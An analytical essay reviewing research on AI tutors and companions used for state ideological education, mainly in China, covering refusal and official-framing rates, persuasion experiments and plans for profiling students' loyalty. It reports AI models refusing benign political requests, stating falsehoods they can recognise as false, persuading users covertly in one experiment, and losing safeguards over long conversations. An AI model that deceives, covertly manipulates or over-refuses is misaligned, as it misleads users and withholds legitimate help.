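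Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave newer models political requests that were identical except for the country in which they were set. Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of requests set in China and 24.0% of those set in a foreign country. American models refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of the others. The Chinese models also refused 53.7% of requests for help organizing people in support of the government, compared with 23.6% of requests to express support. A tutor built on such a model to teach patriotism might therefore refuse to help a pupil plan a pro-government rally.

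An AI tutor can't teach much if it mostly refuses to answer, but newer Qwen models refuse less and more often advance the government's account. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this by testing four generations of the models on sensitive images and names in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. One answer that advanced the government's account described the tanks in Beijing in 1989 as a military parade.

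| Model, oldest to newest | Official framing | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 4.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 21.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 33.0% | 4.6% |

Users can tell from a refusal that something is missing, but not from a fluent official answer. The models tested were small open models, and other AI models scored their answers. Human experts who checked a sample found that the AI judges had missed more than half of the official framing, so the true rates may be higher.

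### Answering a child's own doubt

Suppose a lesson states that the government has ended poverty, and a twelve-year-old tells her tutor that the family next door cannot afford heating. A textbook cannot reply, and a teacher with forty pupils may change the subject. An AI tutor could ask about the neighbours, agree that their situation is hard, blame a slow local office and explain how to apply for help. It could go on answering for as long as she had objections. (The next section, "How far does conversation with AI change what people believe?", covers how well this works.)

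Current Chinese models often fail at this because they refuse to answer, and a child who gets a refusal learns that the subject is forbidden. In Liu's tests, they refused 42% of requests that criticized the government but did not try to organize anyone.

Chatbots can also give in too easily. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) points out that developers often tune them towards reassurance and agreement. A persistent pupil might therefore get a tutor to abandon the official line, or at least to concede that she has a point.

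### Remembering a pupil for years

A schoolteacher usually knows a child for a year or two. An AI tutor could record that a nine-year-old was proud of his grandfather's war medal, and mention it six years later to introduce a lesson on that war. The software does this by saving notes or old transcripts and adding the relevant ones to the model's input before it replies, because the model itself does not usually learn from each conversation.

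Such notes leave things out, and a mistake in them can reappear for years. Developers also keep replacing the underlying model. The four Qwen generations in the table came out within about two years, and their rate of official framing rose nearly sevenfold. A child who kept one tutor through twelve years of school might really have a series of tutors that shared the same notes. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so nobody has yet grown up with a chatbot of this kind.

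A tutor's long memory could also embarrass a regime that changes its official line. If the hero of last year's lessons is now called a traitor, the tutor's records still contain the old version, and the pupil's may too.

### Working out what a pupil believes

Exams only record what pupils are willing to write in them, whereas an AI tutor also receives many unguarded remarks and questions. A fourteen-year-old might ask for help with an essay about an uncle who left the Party, then ask how student visas work, then complain that the history homework is pointless. The state could have a model read months of these conversations and estimate how loyal the pupil is.

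Models can already sort political statements. When Liu and colleagues asked the four Chinese models to classify requests instead of fulfilling them, three correctly labelled criticism as not mobilizing anyone 95.2% of the time. But those requests stated their politics openly. A child's politics are harder to infer from a question about visas, because the child may just want to study engineering abroad.

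Even a fairly accurate system for detecting disaffected pupils would make many mistakes, because most pupils would not be disaffected. Suppose 50 of a school's 1,000 pupils are disaffected, and the system detects 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 40 disaffected pupils and 95 others, so about 70% of the pupils it flagged would not be disaffected. If a tutor gave those 95 pupils extra loyalty lessons, some of them might start to resent the government.

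### Always there, from toddlerhood

Earlier regimes mostly had to wait until a child started nursery or school to teach the child their ideology. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) reports that Curio, an American company, sells stuffed animals that use a language model to talk to children as young as three. A toy like this could sing a song about the president at bedtime, when no teacher is present and the parents may be in another room.

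Some toys already repeat a government's positions. In December 2025 NBC News tested Miiloo, a talking toy that a Chinese company sold on Amazon. The toy said Taiwan was part of China and scolded a tester who asked why Xi Jinping looks like Winnie the Pooh.

Older children use general chatbots in large numbers. Neugnot-Cerioli cites three surveys from 2025:

- The Pew Research Center found that about two-thirds of American teenagers used AI chatbots and around three in ten used them daily.
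- Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, found that most American teenagers had tried AI companions. Knox and colleagues give its figure for regular use as 52%, meaning at least a few times a month.
- Internet Matters, a British non-profit, found that 64% of children aged 9 to 17 had used chatbots, most commonly for schoolwork and information.

These children mostly chose the chatbots themselves, and ChatGPT was the most popular in both countries. The figures show that young people will readily talk to a chatbot, but they do not measure how many would talk freely to one issued by a government ministry.

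Long conversations are also hard to control. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. That November, the American consumer group PIRG reported the same problem in AI toys, which handled awkward questions well at first but less well during longer play. One teddy bear discussed sex with the testers. An AI tutor or companion built to teach a regime's ideology could likewise depart from the official line during a long conversation.

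### Emotional attachment

A thirteen-year-old who has quarrelled with her friends might tell an AI companion about it every night for a week. If the companion later mentions that foreign websites publish lies about the country, she hears the claim from something that has comforted her. In the Internet Matters survey, 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said that chatting with an AI chatbot was like talking to a friend. Among children with special educational needs or certain health conditions, the figure was 50%.

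Neugnot-Cerioli also cites research in which teenagers with poorer family and peer relationships felt more drawn to chatbots that behaved like friends. Other people may have the least influence on these teenagers. Adults can also form strong bonds with chatbots. Knox and colleagues describe users of the companion app Replika who felt guilty about "abandoning" their companion by deleting it or leaving it idle.

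But a company can shut down or change a companion overnight, and the user may blame whoever made the decision. A regime would also have to choose between a companion that always takes the child's side and one that corrects the child's politics. If it corrects the child too often, the child may start to treat it like a teacher and stop confiding in it.

### A teacher without private doubts

East Germany's officials learned to sound convinced in public, but they had careers to protect and could still complain about the Party at home. An AI tutor has no career or private life, and it can teach the same lesson in a capital city and a mountain village without showing doubt.

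A model can still contain facts that its developer trained it to suppress. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3 models often made false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but sometimes answered correctly. When asked to check their own answers, the models identified the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model did. This doesn't necessarily mean that they disbelieve the official line as a person might, but a tutor built on such a model would occasionally tell a pupil the truth.

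Even rare slips add up. Suppose a tutor departs from the official line in one of every 1,000 answers on sensitive subjects, and a pupil asks five such questions a week for twelve years. That makes 3,120 questions. If the slips are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999³¹²⁰ ≈ 96%

Nearly every pupil would hear something forbidden from the state's own tutor, although one odd answer among thousands might make little impression.

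### Controlling what a child finds

Suppose a pupil hears from a cousin that soldiers once shot protesters in the capital, and decides to look it up. Under older censorship, the library would have no book on the subject and the website would not load, which might make the pupil more curious. In a curated information environment, the search tool, the tutor and the companion could all give the same account, that the army restored order after a riot, so the pupil would check three sources and find that they agreed.

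Existing models give inconsistent answers, and even a single model can answer differently depending on the language. In November 2025 CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but 7% in English. A pupil with good English could get a different account of history by switching languages.

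Models from different companies also give different answers. In Quelle's English-language tests, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote posts conveying 96% of harmless political claims but only 18% of those critical of China. GLM 5.2, from another Chinese company, Z.ai, wrote posts conveying 99% of the harmless claims and 92% of the critical ones. To give every child the same answer, a state would have to control every model that children can use, in every language they can read.

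## How far does conversation with AI change what people believe?

Controlling an AI tutor's answers would achieve little if pupils did not believe them. Experiments with adults show that a short conversation with a chatbot can shift someone's opinion on a policy. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. On average, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than people who had no such conversation.

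A conversation was also 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, which suggests an AI tutor could be more persuasive than a textbook with the same argument.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The researchers varied the models and their instructions to see which changes made them more persuasive.

| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Different fine-tuning of the same model (two versions of GPT-4o) | 3.5 |
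| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

In one study, researchers trained a model on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which of a chatbot's draft replies would change the person's mind most. Using these predictions to choose replies made a small open model roughly as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. A ministry could train such a predictor on conversations with every pupil in the country. But it would learn which replies change pupils' stated answers, not their beliefs.

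Personalization helped surprisingly little. Some models were given the person's first rating and the reasons for it, and some were also given nine details such as age and party. Neither version gained more than one point from this information. This is some evidence against the idea that a tutor's file on each pupil would make it far more persuasive, although a tutor could learn far more than nine details in six years.

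Facts mattered more, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling a model to appeal to the person's moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce more errors. When told to use facts and evidence, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors don't seem to have helped, because a model that the researchers told to invent facts was not clearly more persuasive. A regime might do just as well with carefully chosen true facts, as in China's new textbooks.

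A month after talking to GPT-4o, people had kept 36–42% of the change in their opinions.

### Debaters, canvassers and speed

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the issues and prepare for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinions by an average of 8.3 points and professional canvassers by 6.9, while the AI moved them by about 13. After coaching from the same AI, the debaters averaged 9.7 points, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

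AI also raised more money than human canvassers. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Young children read slowly, and a talking toy has to speak at a human pace, so an AI tutor might have little advantage over a talented teacher at that age. But few schools can give each child a tutor as persuasive as a world-champion debater, so an AI that only matched one would still be a large change.

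The effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation study, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations about four and a half months later.

### Eight weeks of hints and one open argument

All these people had agreed to discuss an issue that researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026) tested what happens when an AI brings politics into everyday use. They built their own chatbot, which 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation.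 Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of hints moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On an index of three questions, the hints did have a slight effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. The open conversation had a larger effect than China's textbooks, but Velez and colleagues measured it immediately, not years later.

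One reason for the gap is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, 40% of users never saw a mention. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument. Users whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views didn't change any more. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect built up over time.

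Users rated the covertly persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased than an ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it, though they trusted it about as much.

The result counts against Amodei's forecast that an AI agent could reshape someone's opinions through long familiarity. Users who already had a chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences from it, so the new one had information about them from the start. Still, twelve weeks is much shorter than the years Amodei had in mind, and Velez and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to be restrained.

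A school tutor sets the lesson, so it would not have to wait for a relevant topic to come up. The closest the study came to a lesson was a side experiment in which researchers paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. The users' views moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. State tutors could therefore persuade pupils more effectively in a compulsory civics class than through remarks during maths homework.

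The experiment tested the effect of what a chatbot said. A curated information environment also shapes beliefs by leaving things out, and the students Chen and Yang studied in Beijing underestimated how much they were missing. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on an AI that omits information for years.

### Out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Expectations of AI persuasion rose sharply after Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, reported that a chatbot could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. Psychologists had often argued that such beliefs meet emotional needs and so don't respond to facts. In the study, over 2,000 Americans described a theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then spent about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to that evidence, while the others discussed something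 unrelated. In the first group, belief in the theory fell by about 20% and had not recovered two months later.

*Science* later warned readers about problems with the study's public data and its screening of participants (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*). The corrected data from Costello, Pennycook and Rand cover 2,044 believers and still show that belief in conspiracy theories fell by 20% and stayed lower. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

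The same method can also spread false beliefs. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues recruited Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when told to argue for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when told to argue against it. The standard version raised and lowered belief by about as much. Telling it to use only accurate information cut the increase to 4.6 points. Even then, it could mislead people by choosing and arranging true facts.

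A second conversation, which corrected the first one's false claims, lowered belief by 19.2 points and left people more sceptical than when they started. This would worry a regime, because if a chatbot can weaken belief in a conspiracy theory in eight minutes, a foreign chatbot might also weaken what a state tutor has taught. The ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, describes lasting reductions in that prejudice too in its report *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. Yet antisemitism was still unusually common among Germans half a century after they had attended Nazi schools, so a belief can last simply because nobody argues with it.

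### What is known about children

Young children sometimes defer to machines when adults do not. In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues asked children and adults which of several lines matched another in length. Children aged seven to nine gave the right answer 87% of the time when alone, but 75% when small robots beside them gave wrong answers. About three-quarters of the children's mistakes copied the robots. The robots' answers did not sway the adults.

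In *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?* (2024), Rebecca Stower and colleagues showed children aged three to six a person and a robot naming objects. When both had named objects correctly, the children were more likely to accept the robot's name for a new object than the person's. But learning the name of an object is very different from deciding whether a government deserves to rule.

Children also become fond of robots quickly. Peter Kahn and colleagues (2012) let 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spend fifteen minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Most thought it had feelings and could be a friend, or that they could trust it with secrets, but the 15-year-olds were less likely to think so than the younger children. Attachment to machines may therefore be strongest before the impressionable years begin, which is a problem for a regime.

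Trust might decline less with chatbots than with a robot from 2012. *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026) found that younger American adults judged ChatGPT's answers about climate claims more credible than older adults did. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes research in which people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when it was badly wrong. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, and age made no reliable difference. But frequent users were harder to persuade, so a generation that grows up with chatbots might be harder for them to persuade than its parents were.

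Research on AI companions has mostly looked at safety. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) showed parents and child-development experts extracts from young people's conversations on Character.ai, a companion platform. Parents worried that companions would promote values, including political ones, that conflicted with their family's. The researchers interviewed participants about their concerns but did not measure whether anyone's values had changed.

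*Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) reviewed 100 studies of AI and people under 18. Its nine categories of risk include mental wellbeing and privacy, but not political values. In some of the studies, however, children took questions to the AI instead of their classmates, and quieter pupils asked their teachers even less than before. In Neundorf and Pop-Eleches's terms, this would weaken the rival influences on a child, even if the AI never argued against them.

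Longer studies exist only as simulations. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, had software play users ranging in age from early childhood to their twenties and talk to six AI models for 30 simulated days. The models' behaviour often became less safe over the month. With simulated adolescents, offering a range of viewpoints was among the behaviours that declined most. The study is evidence about how the AI models behave in long relationships, but very weak evidence about children, since no child took part.

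There appears to be no long-run study of how AI affects children's political values, and chatbots are too new for anyone to have followed a child from primary school to adulthood.

### Why the effects cannot simply be multiplied

If one conversation moves an adult 10 points, it is tempting to imagine what a thousand would do to a child. But shifts in opinion fade between conversations. Suppose a pupil has one persuasive conversation a month, each moves the pupil 10 points, and 40% of any shift survives until the next month, roughly as in the 2025 experiments. The total shift approaches

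10 + 10 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.4² + … = 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 points

The pupil is within half a point of this limit after four months, and another twelve years would add almost nothing. Weekly conversations would raise the limit to about 50 points if their effects faded at the same rate. How often the tutor returns to a subject therefore matters more than how many years the lessons continue. Most of the shift would disappear within a few months of the last lesson.

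This rule probably overstates how much people forget. It predicts that practically nothing would remain after ten months, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues still found an effect of 1.9 points. Yet if every weekly conversation left 1.9 points permanently, a pupil would move from one end of a 100-point scale to the other in about a year. Later conversations must add less than earlier ones, because the pupil has already heard the arguments and the people still unconvinced are the hardest to move. Nobody has measured how quickly these returns diminish, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the questions for future research.

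Counter-messages make the total effect even harder to estimate. In the conspiracy experiments, a single correction more than cancelled the original effect. A child might hear a correction from a grandmother, or find no bread in the shop after the tutor has praised the harvest.

Opinions on a single policy are also easier to change than political identities. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans had firm views on it. In the 2024 conspiracy study, belief fell by 12 to 17 points more on average than in the control group, but by only about 6 among people who considered the theory extremely important to how they saw the world. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, less than half the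 typical effect on policy opinions.

People with strong beliefs can still change their minds. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Those who believed most strongly changed the most, though they also had the most room to change. Arguments tailored to people's values did no better than arguments tailored to their information, which fits the weak effect of personalization. But a person can stop believing a fraud claim and remain a Republican, keep the same friends and vote the same way. Loyalty to a regime is more like being a Republican than believing a single claim, and no experiment has tried to create such loyalty through conversation.

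### Why childhood exposure could be stronger

The adult experiments could also underestimate an AI tutor's effect on children. An adult usually has an opinion already, which the AI has to change, but a nine-year-old may never have thought about whether the courts are fair, so the tutor's account would be the first. Edelmann and Kiley's team think most stable adult attitudes date from youth. If an early account becomes part of how a child interprets later events, it might not fade like an adult's new opinion about basic income.

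Schools also avoid the problem that made the covert chatbot fail, because pupils have to attend. A tutor could return to the same subject every week, ask pupils to argue the official position in their own words, and give marks for doing it well. None of the adult experiments included grades, and classmates all learning the same thing would add pressure that a private chat lacks.

Researchers measured the fading in Britain and America, where participants went back to newspapers, friends and rival politicians. Where a government controls what people read and hear, less of what they met afterwards would pull their opinions back. A shift that shrank by 86% in ten months in Britain might last much longer if every source agreed with it. The experiments cannot show how much longer, because no government in either country could impose that agreement.

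## How are states using AI in ideological and patriotic education?

Most of the evidence comes from China, because its government publishes what it wants AI to do in schools. Chinese students at every level take compulsory classes in Party doctrine and patriotism, which officials call ideological and political education (*sizheng*). According to the Ministry of Education's *Opinions on Further Strengthening Ideological Courses in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2022), the purpose of these classes is to teach children to heed the Party from an early age and follow it for ever, which requires more than outward compliance. The ministry also complained that teaching materials were not vivid enough and that teachers needed to improve, two problems that an AI tutor might solve.

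### What the ministry has ordered

In April 2026, China's Ministry of Education and four other government bodies issued the *"AI + Education" Action Plan*, which sets goals for 2030. Four of its 16 clauses are most relevant to ideological and patriotic education.

| Clause | Orders |
|---|---|
| 6 | Large models for ideological and political education, "intelligent learning companions" and digital records of students |
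| 10 | National text collections on subjects that include ideological education, and state-organized education models with stronger "value alignment" |
| 12 | Profiles of students, built from large amounts of data |
| 16 | Security reviews of education models, to keep their output "positive, healthy" and good for society |

These are most of the parts that premise 3 requires: a tutor with approved values, a file on each pupil and control over the text used to train models. The ministry also wants ideological education to be "available at all times", but it has not ordered anyone to combine the parts into one system. It wants the student records so that schools can fit lessons to each student's abilities and interests, and the plan contains nothing about recording loyalty. The plan also doesn't give the ideological models a budget, a deadline of their own or a measure of success.

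Only clauses 6 and 10 of the plan mention ideological education by name. The other clauses cover matters such as AI courses, vocational training, grading, scientific research and computing power, and clause 6 also calls for help for rural schools and disabled pupils.

A year earlier, a committee of the Chinese Ministry of Education had been much more cautious about young children. Its *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025) bars primary pupils from using open-ended generators on their own and teachers from having AI answer pupils' questions in their place. Local authorities are supposed to keep a whitelist of approved tools. The guide does allow younger children to talk to storybook characters drawn from traditional and revolutionary culture. Pupils may also tell an AI assistant about their worries if teachers and parents supervise.

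A school that followed this guidance could not give a seven-year-old a state chatbot to use alone. If the research on impressionable years is right, this restriction would do little to hinder the Party's ideological teaching, because the committee gave the most freedom to high-school pupils, who are just entering those years.

### Robots, coding and village schools

Chinese schoolchildren are more likely to study AI than to be taught politics by it. In *Strengthening Artificial Intelligence Education in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2024), the education ministry set a target of making AI coursework "basically universal" by 2030. The city of Beijing made it compulsory in autumn 2025. NPR's *In China, AI is no longer optional for some kids* (2026) describes a primary school there where pupils learn the basics in third grade, data and coding in fourth, and algorithms in fifth. The computer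 teacher said the lessons would prepare children for later life and give the country skilled workers. She also quoted a slogan about building a strong nation through science, so the course has a patriotic side, but it mainly teaches skills.

Another official aim is to improve rural schools, which struggle to keep experienced teachers and often have very large classes, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Education Experiment*. The anthropologist Andrew Kipnis told ChinaTalk that education reform matters to the Party as "a way of keeping people happy", because parents who hope their child will reach university feel they have a stake in the system. If he is right, an AI tutor might win the Party more support by teaching mathematics well than by teaching Party doctrine. The Party might also lose that support if the child doesn't get into university.

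Money is a serious obstacle in China. Local governments pay about 85% of the cost of public education, and a 2025 ministry white paper promoting AI came with no funding. ChinaTalk cites a contract in the city of Bengbu that works out at roughly 800 yuan per student per year, and a literature review that estimated rural areas were short 8.5 million computers. Giving every child an AI tutor would therefore require buying devices first. One school in Gansu reportedly spent two-thirds of its budget on its internet connection. Since 2018 the ministry has also told schools to limit electronic devices to 30% of teaching time, to protect children's eyesight.

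### Chatbots at the universities

Ideological chatbots are further along at universities. Yuan and Huang, in *Artificial Intelligence Empowers the Paradigm Shift in Ideological and Political Education*, report that many universities have introduced them, for purposes that include welcoming new students and Party and Youth League work. They name three systems:

- Qing Xiaoda, a study companion at Tsinghua University
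- Ai Huadao, an ideological chatbot at Huazhong University of Science and Technology
- Chip Partner, a general assistant at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China.

Fan Qianrou (2026) writes in *How AI Can Improve Ideological and Political Education at Universities* that students can ask chatbots like these about political theory or personal troubles at any hour. Universities can also use them to send selected political material to each student on anniversaries. However, Fan credits Ai Huadao to the University of Electronic Science and Technology, so at least one of these accounts is wrong about who built it. Neither account gives figures for how many students use the chatbots or what they ask.

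The chatbots are also meant to save staff time. Chinese universities employ counsellors who look after students' welfare and guide them politically. Liu Yang and Shen Zhao (2025) write in *China Youth Daily* that universities want chatbots to take over routine work so that counsellors can concentrate on individual guidance and "deep" ideological leadership.

A report on ordinary university subjects gives a better idea of how students use course chatbots. Li Ruixuan's *When Teaching Agents "Permeate" the Campus* (2026) covered a national teaching competition in which almost every finalist had built a chatbot into a course. Wu Jinjun, who teaches pharmacology in Guangzhou, said students used to crowd round during breaks to ask about the course, then about life in general. Now they ask the chatbot, sometimes at two in the morning, and their questions are all about pharmacology. The system stores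 every conversation and draws a six-sided chart of each student's abilities.

Wu's students seem to have taken their academic questions to AI but not their questions about life, which their teacher now hears less often. This is one teacher's impression, but it is a reason to doubt that an AI tutor will become a student's confidant.

### Arguing for the losing side

Sun Haidong (2026), in *Guiding Students to Use AI Well, Turning "Listening" into "Inquiry"*, describes first-hand the use of AI in an ideological class at Nankai University. The textbook states that several schools of thought competed in modern China until history and the people chose Marxism. Students used to underline that sentence and memorize it for the exam. Sun instead assigned each group one of the rival schools, such as reformism or anarchism. The students used AI to find its leading figures and main claims, then argued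 its case against the other groups.

The reformists struggled when someone asked whether China could have waited for gradual change. Another group searched original documents for evidence supporting its school and decided that the school's ideas could never have worked in China. Sun reports that by the end the students had concluded for themselves that the alternatives to Marxism were impractical. One student told Sun afterwards that the choice of Marxism had been just a line in a book until that day.

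In another lesson, groups of students used AI to draw the same historical event. One group drew a crowd, another a secret meeting by lamplight, and a third a newspaper boy in the street. Sun told them that no picture was wrong, since each showed how the students imagined the past, and then turned to the textbook for what had really happened.

Both lessons let students explore freely but end at the official answer. This could well be more persuasive than a lecture, because people may hold more firmly to a conclusion they think they reached themselves. But a student who researches anarchism properly might come to like it. Sun doesn't mention any student who did, but a teacher would be unlikely to report one in *Guangming Daily*, a Party newspaper. Sun also gives no measurements and credits the teacher more than the software. Sun uses the AI's mistakes to teach students to check what it says,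 and a regime might not want them to apply that habit to everything.

### Looking for students whose thinking "deviates"

In *What Kind of "AI Teacher" Do Ideological Courses Need?* (*China Education Daily*, 17 November 2026), Wang Shuai, an associate professor in Guizhou, proposes dividing the work of university ideological courses between AI and teachers. Before class, the AI would collect students' questions and profile what each student understands. In class, the teacher would lead discussion and keep control of its values. Afterwards, the AI would mark the homework while the teacher gave one-to-one guidance to students whose thinking "deviates".

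Wang also observes that students like to talk anonymously and often avoid discussing their doubts with staff face to face. They would open up more to an AI because the conversation could put less pressure on them. Wang does not explain whether teachers would see these conversations. If teachers did, students would presumably find out after the first few had received guidance, and stop opening up.

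In *Strategies for AI to Support the Development of Ideological Courses*, Lu Junxian and Zhou Lixia (2026) would go further by having AI analyse homework, discussions and reports on practical work for signs of a student's values and emotional attitudes, and by including "value identification" in the assessment. Zhang Liang and Yu Ling (2026), in *Taking "AI + Ideological Education" Deeper*, propose automatic marking and new evaluation tools for ideological courses. These are suggestions in newspapers, and none shows that a university grades students' beliefs by machine.

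Jia Liu's *Construction and Effect Evaluation of AI-Empowered Personalized Teaching Model* (2026) describes such a system in operation. The software uses students' written reflections, online discussions and counselling records to sort university students into three problem groups: those weak in theory, those with ambiguous values and those with little enthusiasm. It also tries to separate "value confusion" from "simple disagreement" by checking whether a student understands the material and whether the student's opinions change over time. It treats shifting opinions as a sign of confusion and a consistent view as a sign of disagreement.

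The confused students then receive case discussions and one-to-one counselling. Liu describes no treatment for students who steadily disagree. Focusing on the confused students is a sensible way to raise the average, but the strong claim depends on the students this leaves out.

Some schools also monitor pupils, although the published descriptions are probably exaggerated. ChinaTalk examined three cases that the technology company Alibaba had praised in a white paper. A primary school in Wuhan used AI to assess the mental health of more than 800 pupils, apparently by having them stand in front of a machine that analyses facial expressions. The system identified 15 pupils with unhealthy mood swings and three with serious problems. At a Chengdu school, cameras supposedly measured attention from pupils' faces, but ChinaTalk found no other source that confirmed this. All three cases concerned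 mood, attention or schoolwork, not politics, but a school could later use the same equipment for other purposes.

### A very large effect from a very weak study

Liu tested the personalized system on 1,200 students at three universities. For 16 weeks, half took a compulsory course on morality and the rule of law in the usual way, and half took it with the AI system. On a 100-point questionnaire about mainstream values, scores rose from 75.8 to 78.5 among students taught the usual way and from 76.2 to 91.2 among those who used the AI system.

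The AI group therefore gained 12.3 points more than the other group. Scores at the start had a standard deviation of about 8.4, so the effect was

(15.0 − 2.7) ÷ 8.4 ≈ 1.5 standard deviations

China's rewritten high-school textbooks shifted attitudes by 0.1 to 0.2. If Liu's figure were right, one semester with this software would have shifted them at least seven times as much.

There are good reasons not to believe it. The AI group spent 28.7 hours studying online, compared with 10.2 for the others, and also had virtual-reality scenes and one-to-one counselling. Liu describes another comparison, in which some students received tailored materials and others received the same amount chosen at random. This could have isolated the effect of personalization, but Liu never reports the results.

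Liu also claims that neither students nor teachers knew who was in which group, which is hard to believe because only one group had counselling and virtual reality. Liu reports the final scores without any measure of how much students varied. The interview results state that 88.3% of the AI group's students found the virtual-reality scenes appealing, but Liu interviewed 30 students, and no group of 30 or fewer can produce that percentage.

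Even without its flaws, Liu's study would have measured only students' questionnaire answers, which may not reflect their beliefs. The students had spent months in a system that assessed their values and counselled those who gave "wrong" answers. In De Juan and colleagues' study, East German conscripts gave more socialist answers while the state was watching. Liu accepts that one semester is too short to show lasting effects. A more convincing study would give both groups equal teaching time and have outsiders question the students anonymously a year or two later.

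### Teachers' worries about the machine

Chinese specialists worry that AI will stray from the Party's values. Wang argues that general-purpose models are poorly suited to ideological teaching because developers train them on open text and aim for neutrality, whereas these courses put values first. Wang urges universities to build their own vetted text collections instead of following the trend of buying generic products. The Beijing Municipal Education Commission shares some of this concern. Its *Work Plan for AI Applications in Education* lists ideology among the risks to guard against, along with ethics and mental laziness.

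Yang Yunxia's *The Generation and Elimination of Hallucinations in AI-enabled Ideological and Political Education* sorts the errors into three kinds. Models get facts wrong, such as the date of a historical event or the official name of a doctrine. They reason badly, for instance by treating individual development and collectivism as opposites. They also favour other values, concluding that liberalism or individualism is best. Yang partly blames foreign training text, but also complains that answers become incoherent when models deliberately avoid sensitive words, so censorship can undermine the lessons it is meant to protect.

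Zhang Guoqi and Duan Ganghui (2026), in *From "General" to "Vertical"*, describe how a university could turn a general model such as DeepSeek into an ideological one without much computing power:

1. Write prompts that draw out what the model already knows about the subject.
2. Upload approved material and connect the model to databases such as the Party's own theory collection.
3. Have a panel of experts rate its answers, and use their ratings to improve it.

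The panel would prioritize "value correctness", which includes agreement with Party policy and the absence of "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts that question its version of history. Panel members would first score answers independently and anonymously, then settle disagreements by democratic centralism, the Party's rule that members may debate but must accept the collective decision.

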